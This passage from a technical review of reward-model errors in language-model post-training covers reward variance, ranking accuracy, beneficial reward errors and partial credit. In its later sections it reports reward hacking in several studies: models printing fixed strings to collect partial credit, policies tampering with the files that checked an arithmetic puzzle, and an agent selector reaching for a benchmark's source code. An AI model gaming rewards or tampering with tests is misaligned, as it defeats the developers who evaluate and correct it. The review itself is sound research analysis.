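*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find such errors before training. In its simplest model, the starting policy produces bad outputs with a small probability $\epsilon$, and the judge overrates each of them by $1+\gamma$. The mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$, which is tiny if $\epsilon$ is. But under enough optimization pressure, the policy produces almost only bad outputs. Labeling a random sample of the starting policy's outputs is a poor way to find these errors, because the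 sample will contain few bad outputs.

The demonstration used trivia questions on which a user had first stated a wrong belief. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer, and a deliberately bad judge rewarded agreement with the user. Before optimization, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The exact tilt toward the judge's scores, at a strength equivalent to β = 0.25 here, raised the error rate to 37.7%. Replacing the judge's score with the truth on 256 answers sampled from the original model still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct.

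The paper's remedy is to label answers from a different distribution, the "envelope". The envelope starts from the policy that optimizing the current judge would produce and gives extra weight to that policy's rarer outputs. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error fell to 2.1%.

In a more realistic test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, and so overrated notes that invented them. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, and Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the revised judge's preferences. When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and rated quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share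 fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" ratings in place of physicians, so the results show that the method brings a weak judge closer to a strong one, which may make systematic errors of its own.

The identity also fails if a signal is calibrated across prompts but not within them, because a policy can only change its answer to a hard question, not swap the question for an easier one. In the next example, the easy prompt and the hard prompt are equally common.

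| Prompt | Score | Starting probability | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Across all prompts, answers with a score of 0.6 have an average true value of 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6, and those with a score of 0.4 average 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.4, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet for each prompt, the answer with the higher score is worse. Always choosing it raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.60 but lowers the average true value from 0.50 to 0.40.

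A judge could produce this pattern by recognizing easy questions and marking all the usual answers to them generously. The identity requires calibration within each prompt because $Z$, and therefore the weight $w$, differs between prompts. The usual calibration test pools all the prompts, so it would miss the problem. Pairwise training also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, but that constant doesn't affect the policy.

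Finally, training may change the mix of outputs that share a score. The calibrated signal's 0.909 is correct only while full answers outnumber fabricated ones by ten to one. The exact tilt preserves that ratio because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, but training in practice may not. In the model with one logit per answer, the first policy-gradient step raises the full answer's logit by 0.051 and the fabricated answer's by only 0.005, so the mix improves. If the bad answer were the more common of two tied answers, the same effect would make the mix worse.

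With shared parameters, the shift could favor either kind of answer. Fabricated answers might, for example, have a confident tone that training rewards elsewhere. If the two kinds became equally common and replaced all others, the average score would still be 0.909 but the average true value would be 0.5, a change that the scores alone could not reveal.

The standard defense is to collect fresh human comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. This corrects for the new mix of outputs and for errors that have become common. Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that each round requires another batch of annotations and another training run.

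## A perfectly ranked reward that is nearly flat

The flat signal in the medical example ranked every answer correctly, but KL-regularized training gained very little from it. Razin and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training has this problem in general, then looked for it in language models of up to about three billion parameters. Their result challenges the usual practice of choosing the reward model with the highest ranking accuracy on a benchmark.

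### Low variance means slow training

The theorem covers any language model that writes its answers token by token. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and very small training steps. Let $V_0$ be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Pick any prompt and any measure of quality, such as the true reward, and let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise its expected value on that prompt by $\gamma$. Then

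$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{8L^2J^2}\,V_0^{-1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the model's next-token logits to its parameters during training, and $c$ is a constant below 1 that depends on $\gamma$ and the KL coefficient β. The bound doesn't depend on ranking accuracy, so when the variance is low enough, the proxy reward and the true reward both rise slowly even if the ranking is perfect.

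The proof starts from the fact that a policy gradient pushes each output in proportion to its lead over the average score. Take one prompt with variance $V$, ignore the KL penalty, and split the outputs at a distance $d$ from the average. Outputs within $d$ of the average contribute at most $2LJd$ to the gradient. Outputs farther away may have large leads, but by Chebyshev's inequality their combined probability is at most $V/d^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJV/d^2$. Setting $d=V^{1/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $V^{1/3}$ and gives

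$$\big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big\|\le 6LJ\,V^{1/3}$$

A small gradient at the start isn't enough, because it might grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient. The variance changes at a rate that depends on its own gradient and on the objective's gradient, and both shrink when the variance is low. The result is

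$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le 24L^2J^2\,V^{4/3},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}V^{-1/3}\ge-8L^2J^2$$

When the variance is low, $V^{-1/3}$ starts out large and can fall at a rate of at most $8L^2J^2$. Until it has fallen substantially, the parameters have hardly moved, so no expected reward can have risen much. Dividing $V_0^{-1/3}$ by $8L^2J^2$ gives the time in the theorem.

The bound is too loose to predict real training times, since $8L^2$ alone is about two million for answers of up to 512 tokens. The cube root also understates the effect of flatness. The flat signal in the medical example has 1/400 of the true value's variance, which raises the bound 7.4-fold. But dividing every reward by 20, which reduces the variance by the same factor of 400, makes training with exact gradients and no KL penalty take 20 times as long.

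### What this means for choosing a reward model

A perfect ranking can therefore lead to arbitrarily slow learning. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that has a separate logit for each possible answer. For any starting policy, they construct two reward models. The first ranks every answer correctly but keeps all its scores within $1/T$ of one another. The time needed to raise the true reward by training with it grows in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The second gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and ranks all the rest backwards, with scores close to zero. If there are 1,000 possible answers, its ranking accuracy is at most 0.2%, but training with it raises the true reward in a time that depends mainly on how often the starting policy produces the good answer.

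The second model is much better than its accuracy suggests, because it gives a good answer a clearly higher reward than the others. The full theorem holds for almost any pair of accuracies, so it doesn't show that accurate models are generally worse. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning.

The result also depends on the optimizer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, since only the order of the responses matters. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three learned reward models gave similar results in best-of-n, but when they guided PPO training of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, true reward soon began to fall with two of them. The cause was not flatness but reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the proxy.

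It also follows that the best reward model differs from policy to policy. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and each of two reward models gives a high score to one of them and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer learns quickly from the first model. It learns almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all of its outputs the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer, so no single leaderboard could rank the two reward models correctly for both policies.

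### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on 10,000 example answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a public reward model called ArmoRM as a substitute for the true reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many language models. They used four-fifths of the prompts to train reward models and the remaining 8,284 to train the policy with RLOO.

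Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their training pairs, with the share of on-policy pairs ranging from 0 to 100%. On-policy pairs were answers sampled from the starting policy, and off-policy pairs were answers from UltraFeedback. The researchers used ArmoRM to pick the winner in both kinds of pair. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but reduced the gaps between scores.

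| Reward signal | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Flattened copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trained models rank in nearly opposite orders in the two accuracy columns. The model trained only on UltraFeedback's pairs was the best of the five at ranking UltraFeedback's answers and the worst at ranking Pythia's. In a repeat with the smaller Pythia-1B, the model trained only on on-policy pairs correctly ranked 66.2% of the policy's own pairs but only 54.6% of UltraFeedback's, little better than chance. Public benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, so they could easily give the wrong model the higher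 score. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking.

The flattened copy raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate trained models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself. The variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, compared with −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for off-policy accuracy. The average of the variance and the two accuracies predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940.

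These correlations come from only six proxies, the five trained models and the flattened copy. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, higher variance always comes with higher on-policy accuracy, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends on one unusual point, the flattened copy.

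Repeats with Pythia-1B gave weaker results. The table shows each measure's correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards normalized differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as the true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
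| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback first | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

In the last setting, the five trained models had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755), which Razin and colleagues suggest is why variance predicted so little. That seems reasonable, but it means variance is mainly useful for spotting unusually flat reward models. Only the combined measure did well in most settings, as one would expect if a useful reward model needs both properties.

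The flattened copy is flattened for only half of the training prompts. Multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 for those prompts and leaving the rest unchanged made the copy more like a good reward signal that is missing for half the prompts than one that is faint everywhere. The drop in average variance from 0.256 to 0.111 would raise the theorem's bound by only 32%. Razin and colleagues also tried other shares of prompts and other scaling factors, and the trends were much the same.

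The results also describe only early training. One epoch covered half of the prompts, so the longest runs, at six epochs, went through them three times. With the learned proxies, the true reward leveled off sooner in longer runs and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Training on the accurate signals also reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, so it changed the starting model less. A sharp proxy may therefore suit a short run better than a long one. The simulated preferences are another limit, because the variance of 0.256 describes ArmoRM's scores, and human preferences may vary more or less.

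### Four public reward models

Razin and colleagues tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy by training several policies for two epochs with each of four public reward models. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, which measures ranking accuracy, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The variance, on-policy accuracy and proxy gain below are for Pythia-1B. The last three columns give the gain in true reward for Pythia-1B, for Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, and for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

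| Reward model | RewardBench | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Pythia-1B | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 0.705 | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

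Each of the three policies gained most from a different reward model, although on Pythia-1B the lead of GRM-Gemma-2-2B over RM-Tulu-V2-8B is within the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama, despite being 16 points behind the leader on RewardBench.

RM-Gemma-2B shows most clearly the risk of relying on variance. It had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate of the four reward models. With Pythia-1B as the policy, the proxy reward rose by 0.474 and the true reward by only 0.108, the smallest true-reward gain for that policy.

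Razin and colleagues ran the same comparison on three larger policies of roughly three billion parameters. None of the six policies gained most from the reward model with the highest variance. For four of the six, the reward model that produced the largest gain had the highest on-policy accuracy or tied for it, and for the other two its accuracy was within 0.006 of the highest. Several of the margins are too small to mean much. Still, for these ordinary reward models, whose variances for any one policy differ by less than 40%, on-policy accuracy was a better guide than variance.

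### Could one simply rescale the reward?

Low variance could simply reflect the units of a reward signal, so Razin and colleagues normalized every signal before training. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and rescaled each signal so that its scores on all 5,000 answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The variances reported above are therefore roughly shares of a total of 1. About 26% of ArmoRM's variance came from differences between answers to the same prompt, compared with 63% for the reward model trained only on on-policy pairs. The rest came from differences between prompts, which the policy can't exploit. This normalization puts ArmoRM at a disadvantage because its standard deviation mostly reflects differences between prompts, and dividing by it shrinks the gaps that training uses. This may partly explain why the learned proxies at first did better than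 the true reward.

The second normalization, in the third row of the correlation table, avoids this problem. It divides each signal by the square root of its average variance within prompts, so every signal has the same average variance. The correlation between the original variance and the gain in true reward fell from 0.409 to 0.279. Since the theorem's $V_0$ is now equal for all the signals, it can't explain the remaining differences. The flattened copy still differs because half of its prompts have scores that are 1,000 times too close together.

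A single constant can't fix that, because it would scale the rewards on the intact half of the prompts by the same factor. Razin and colleagues also argue that when the variance is low, noise may dominate gradient estimates from a few samples, and that rescaling would amplify the noise. In preliminary runs, rescaling didn't change their trends, probably in part because all the runs used Adam. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor mostly cancels and only the balance with the KL penalty changes.

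The argument about noise applies to errors in the scores, as in the noisy version of the medical example, but not to sampling noise, which shrinks along with the signal. For example, if a reward is exactly the true reward divided by 1,000, multiplying it by 1,000 restores the original gradient estimates.

GRPO would be a better test, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the factor of 0.001 almost exactly. Training on the flattened copy should work about as well as training with ArmoRM. But Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public reward models. Pythia-1B gained most from GRM-Gemma-2-2B, the model with the lowest variance (0.131, against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others). For the fine-tuned Llama, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, a spread within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest proxy gains but never the largest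 true gain.

The objection therefore holds for the flattened copy, whose small gaps are all correct and need only a separate scale for each prompt. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model gives a policy's answers similar scores because it can't distinguish them.

### The "accuracy paradox"

The idea that a more accurate reward model may produce a worse policy predates the theorem. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They stopped training their reward models at different points, which gave accuracies from 0.49 to 0.69 for models scoring relevance, 0.64 to 0.77 for factuality and 0.44 to 0.70 for completeness. They then trained the policies with PPO until the KL divergence passed a threshold, and graded the results with separate reward models.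 On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the most accurate reward models did not produce the best policies, and they suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. Razin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that accuracy isn't enough. Low reward variance is another possible explanation, because the KL threshold kept the policies close to their starting point, and in short training a sharper but less accurate reward can produce a better policy. On relevance and completeness, the reward model behind the best policy did give more variable rewards than the most accurate one. On factuality, Chen and colleagues first report that the best policy's reward model gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one, and later that it gave more variable rewards.

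But the variance in that study appears to be how much rewards varied over the course of training. The theorem concerns the spread of scores among a starting policy's answers to one prompt, which Chen and colleagues don't report. Their most accurate reward models may not have been the flattest, since longer training often pushes a classifier's scores further apart. Noise could also produce much of the pattern. Only one reward model per task can be the most accurate, so if the results are noisy, the best policy will usually come from a different one. The models that graded the policies were only about 70 to 78% accurate. So variance is still an untested explanation of the paradox.

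### Evidence from 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated the main experiment with learned reward models. The closest follow-up comes from the same group. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each and found that no version of ranking accuracy correlated above 0.4 with the gain in true reward. This supports the claim that accuracy alone is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that variance is a better one.

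*RAGEN-2* provides the best independent evidence for the mechanism. It trained language-model agents on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and sorted the prompts by reward variance. The part of the gradient from the task grew steadily with the variance, while the part from the KL and entropy terms stayed the same size. Updates on low-variance prompts were therefore mostly regularization. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found the same in an extreme case, 190 mathematics problems on which 512 attempts had all earned the same reward.

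RAGEN-2 also trained four agents, each on only one quarter of the Sokoban prompts at every step. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of the puzzles and the next one 19.5%, while the agents trained on the two lowest quarters solved 10.7% and 11.0%. This experiment directly changes which puzzles the agent learns from, but not the reward function. The low-variance puzzles may also have been less useful for other reasons, such as the agent always failing them.

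Choosing puzzles with naturally high variance helped more than increasing the variance artificially. When RAGEN-2 kept all the puzzles but used only the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%. Choosing the high-variance puzzles raised it to 23.6%. According to the paper, forcing scores apart on a prompt where they are nearly equal amplifies noise.

*p1* (2026) optimized the standing instructions given to a model, without training the model, on ten competition mathematics problems taken one at a time. The gains were larger on problems where the choice of instructions made more difference to the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) identified combining a judge's ratings on several criteria into one score as a common cause of flatness. The combined score had a variance of 0.10 within a prompt, while some of the separate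 categories had a variance of 0.20. Developers have also begun to sample training prompts in proportion to their reward variance, according to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026).

Selecting prompts for high reward variance can also reduce success. In one RAGEN-2 setting, all the prompts had similar variances, and discarding those with the lowest variance reduced the success rate by 5 percentage points. In another test, on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent may slip and move in an unintended direction, selecting high-variance prompts helped when up to half of the moves were random. The advantage disappeared when 80 to 100% were random, because the rewards then differed mainly through luck.

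## Reward errors that speed learning up

Training can be slow even with a reward that ranks every answer correctly, if that reward is too flat. Shang and colleagues prove that a wrong score can make the true reward rise faster than the right score would. They classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on policy-gradient training, regardless of size.

### An output's pull on the policy

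The theory covers a linear softmax policy. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and the policy has one parameter vector $\theta$:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle}}{\sum_z e^{\langle\phi(z),\theta\rangle}}$$

Let $A(z)=r(z)-\bar r$ be the advantage of output $z$, its lead over the policy's current average score. Under exact gradients, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

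$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The first term is the output's effect on itself. The sum adds the effects of other outputs whose features overlap with those of $y$. If the features are perpendicular and have length 1, the sum is zero, which leaves the rule from the medical example, an output's probability times its lead over the average.

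Two kinds of error hardly matter under this rule. An output that scores below average has a negative advantage and loses probability. The average score never falls during training, so the output stays below average, and it makes little difference whether its score is slightly or badly wrong. A very improbable output, like the fabricated answer early in training, has little effect on training however wrong its score is.

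| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A likely bad output scores above average but below the best one | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output has a wrong score that is still below average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| An output with a wrong score is very improbable at the start | Benign |
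| A likely, mediocre output gets a low score | Beneficial: training doesn't stall on it |

### How a mediocre answer stalls training

Suppose a model can answer a programming question with a correct program, a mostly working one, or a broken one. The rewards and probabilities below come from one of the simulations by Shang and colleagues, with its three bad outputs merged into one. The average true reward starts at exactly 0. The last two columns show what happens if the reward signal wrongly scores the mostly working program as low as the broken one.

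| Program | Starting probability | True reward | Push on its logit | Faulty reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 1 | +0.050 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mostly working | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.400 | −1 | −0.050 |
| Broken | 0.45 | −1 | −0.450 | −1 | −0.045 |

With the true reward, the mostly working program gets eight times the push of the correct one, because it is ten times as likely. With the faulty reward, only the correct program gains. The next table shows both runs, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1.

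| Steps | Chance of correct program, true reward | Average true reward | Chance of correct program, faulty reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on the true reward makes the correct program less likely for more than 1,000 steps. The correct program takes about 5,700 steps to reach a probability of 0.9 with the true reward, compared with about 130 with the faulty one. But the faulty reward does much worse for the first 100 steps, so the error helps only if training continues past that point.

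Choosing the signal with the higher initial reward variance would be a mistake here, since the variance is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the faulty one. Shang and colleagues note that the true reward's variance collapses later, once the policy produces almost only the mediocre output. In the example, it is about 0.01 after 1,000 steps.

Their main theorem compares the two training times in general. Let $\pi_0(y_\star)$ be the starting probability of the best output, and assume perpendicular features. With constants that depend on the rewards, the starting policy and the target, the time to get close to the best output satisfies

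$$t_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ c\,\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13},\qquad t_{\text{faulty}}\ \le\ C\,\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$$

As the best output's initial probability shrinks, the difference between these times grows without limit. In the proof, the best output's probability keeps falling until the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, at which point the gradient nearly vanishes.

Because the exponents differ by only 1/13, the best output has to become 8,192 times rarer for the guaranteed ratio between the times to double. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must make up 4 to 8% of the total. The simulations start far outside that range, with the best output at 5, 10 or 15%, yet training still stalls, and it stalls for longer when the best output is rarer. So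 the effect seems to be much more common than the theorem alone establishes.

The broken programs are what sustain the trap. They drag the average down, which leaves the mostly working program above average. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for getting out when there are three outputs with rewards $r_1>r_2>r_3$ and the policy has nearly settled on the middle one. The best output's logit grows fastest only if

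$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)}\ \ge\ \frac{r_2-r_3}{2(r_1-r_2)}$$

In the example, the correct program has to be 4.5 times as likely as the broken one. In the paper's own test, which used rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary policy gradient took over 7,000 iterations to escape.

Mei and Osband avoid the trap by changing the update rule instead of the scores. Their rule gives little weight to outputs that are both below average and rare, and in its limiting form it ignores all below-average outputs. They also construct a case in which shared parameters make the method fail, though it outperformed ordinary policy gradient in a test with a small neural network. Using false scores is therefore only one way to avoid the trap, and it requires knowing which outputs are mediocre.

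### A ranking accuracy that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used the categories to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They estimate this average from ten sampled answers. A reward model's harm-aware accuracy can therefore vary with the policy.

The table gives the rank correlation between each accuracy measure and the gain in true reward for their four policies and 13 reward models. RLOO is the optimizer, and ArmoRM serves as the true reward. Regret is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

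| Policy | Correlation, standard | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, standard | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The improvement is noticeable for the two Llama models and close to zero for the others. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.40 isn't clearly different from zero. Regret also drops for both Llama models because of a single change in which reward model is chosen, from Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B to GRM-Llama3.2-3B. For Qwen, the two measures were identical for 10 of the 13 reward models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no instruction training, so its own answers probably scored so low that few of the dataset's answers fell below their average.

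Neither measure predicted the effects of training with InternLM2-1.8B-reward. Its standard accuracy of 0.828 was in the middle of the 13 reward models. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any of them, but it lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.945, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original model's only 0.9% of the time. The harm-aware accuracy for Llama was 0.850, which did not indicate this harm.

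Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers, since errors there are benign according to the theory. This did not help consistently. The choice of prompts for measuring accuracy mattered more. Every version of the measure predicted the results much less well on the RewardBench 2 benchmark than on the policy's own training prompts.

### When partial credit hurts

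The same reasoning applies to tasks that a program can check. If the goal is a fully correct answer, half a point for a half-correct answer is a mediocre reward for a failure. The policy can get stuck on half-correct answers when they are much more likely than correct ones.

To test this, Shang and colleagues added two formatting constraints to ordinary prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. In one pair, the answer had to start with a verb, which is easy, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, which is very hard. The model learned only the easier constraint under partial credit but could learn both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the model was about equally likely to meet either constraint at the start, both rewards usually worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and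 OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved similarly.

With the all-or-nothing reward, however, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, because fully correct answers were too rare. With partial credit, the model quickly learned both constraints for some other pairs with very unequal starting probabilities, including some where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Starting probabilities alone are therefore not enough to decide which reward to use.

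*Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B to write programs in Lua and gave 0.2 points to programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The model often called its answer a "draft" and printed a fixed string such as "0". During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full reward, and the model's final scores were lower than those of a model trained without the partial reward.

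Partial credit may be the only usable signal when the model almost never succeeds. On two sets of logic puzzles, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that an all-or-nothing reward worked better on the easier set, which the base model sometimes solved completely. On the harder set, the all-or-nothing reward failed, while partial credit worked to a limited extent. Shang and colleagues point to earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start. *Beyond Binary* (2026) keeps partial credit for code but weights the tests by difficulty, because it finds that the plain pass rate, which counts all tests equally, misguides training.

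### Where the theory stops

The most consequential simplification is the assumption that different outputs have perpendicular features. A nearly correct program resembles a correct one, so training on the first may well make the second more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that if the features of the mediocre and best outputs overlap enough, the mediocre output helps the policy reach the best one, and the error of scoring it low, which was beneficial under the perpendicular assumption, can permanently prevent the policy from settling there. If the features point in opposing directions, the stall gets longer, and for some starting policies the true reward never rises above the mediocre level. These overlaps are hard to measure in a large language model, so it is hard to tell in advance whether an error will help.

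The assumption of exact gradients matters less, since the simulations stalled in the same way when the policy learned from sampled outputs. Sampling could even make the stall worse, because at the worst point in the programming example, about 90% of groups of eight would consist entirely of mostly working programs and so give no gradient. But when a correct program does appear, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges its small lead in reward. The theory also covers only a single prompt, and Shang and colleagues leave open how errors on different prompts interact.

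The benefit also depends on the optimizer. In the programming example, best-of-10 gives an average true reward of 0.88 with the true scores and 0.37 with the faulty ones. The faulty scores do worse because, when none of the ten draws is a correct program, the choice between mostly working and broken programs is random.

### Do rare errors stay harmless?

The claim that errors on improbable outputs are benign comes with a time limit. Suppose the outputs with wrong scores have a total starting probability of at most

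$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Shang and colleagues prove that, up to training time $T$, the policy then stays within $\epsilon$ (in total variation distance) of the one that the true reward would have produced. With $B=1$, each extra unit of time reduces the permitted probability about 22,000-fold. The 130 steps in the programming example amount to 13 units, and for $\epsilon=0.01$ and an error of 1 the permitted probability would be below $10^{-50}$. The proof therefore says very little about long training.

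In theory, reward errors can still do harm in the long run. For a policy with one logit per output, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after $t$ updates the expected score is within $5/(t\,c_t^2)$ of the maximum, where $c_t$ is the lowest probability the top-scoring output has had so far. If that output is a rare mistake by the reward model, the policy eventually settles on it. The expected score would be within 0.1 of the maximum after at most 500,000 updates if the output's probability never fell below 1%. A KL penalty can keep the policy from settling on the mistake, but only if it outweighs the mistake's score advantage.

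In experiments, language models sometimes find rare exploits during training, but not reliably. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes. Some policies that rarely cheated at first found the exploit and quickly came to cheat on half of their attempts, while others that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Sampling more attempts per prompt made policies reach it sooner. The runs averaged about 260 attempts per step, so an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt would turn up roughly every 40 steps.

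Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, let models either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that defined and checked it. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned those that had not on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but during it Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two planted biases went unexploited throughout a standard run because the behavior they rewarded was uncommon. The paper predicts that models would exploit them in much longer training, but does not test this.

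As the fabricated answer showed, a rare wrong answer that gets the top score is harmless in best-of-n only while $n$ is far below $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of sampling that answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes two phases for learned reward models. They select well from a few answers, but a large $n$ brings in unusual answers that they misjudge.

Selection does not always reach the second phase. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) had a selector model choose among candidate actions at each turn of an agent's work. A judge found reward hacking in 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, with no significant increase over agents that worked without a selector. In one of those 17, though, the selector itself chose the shortcut, an action that tried to reach the benchmark's source code on the reasoning that the expected answer was probably there.

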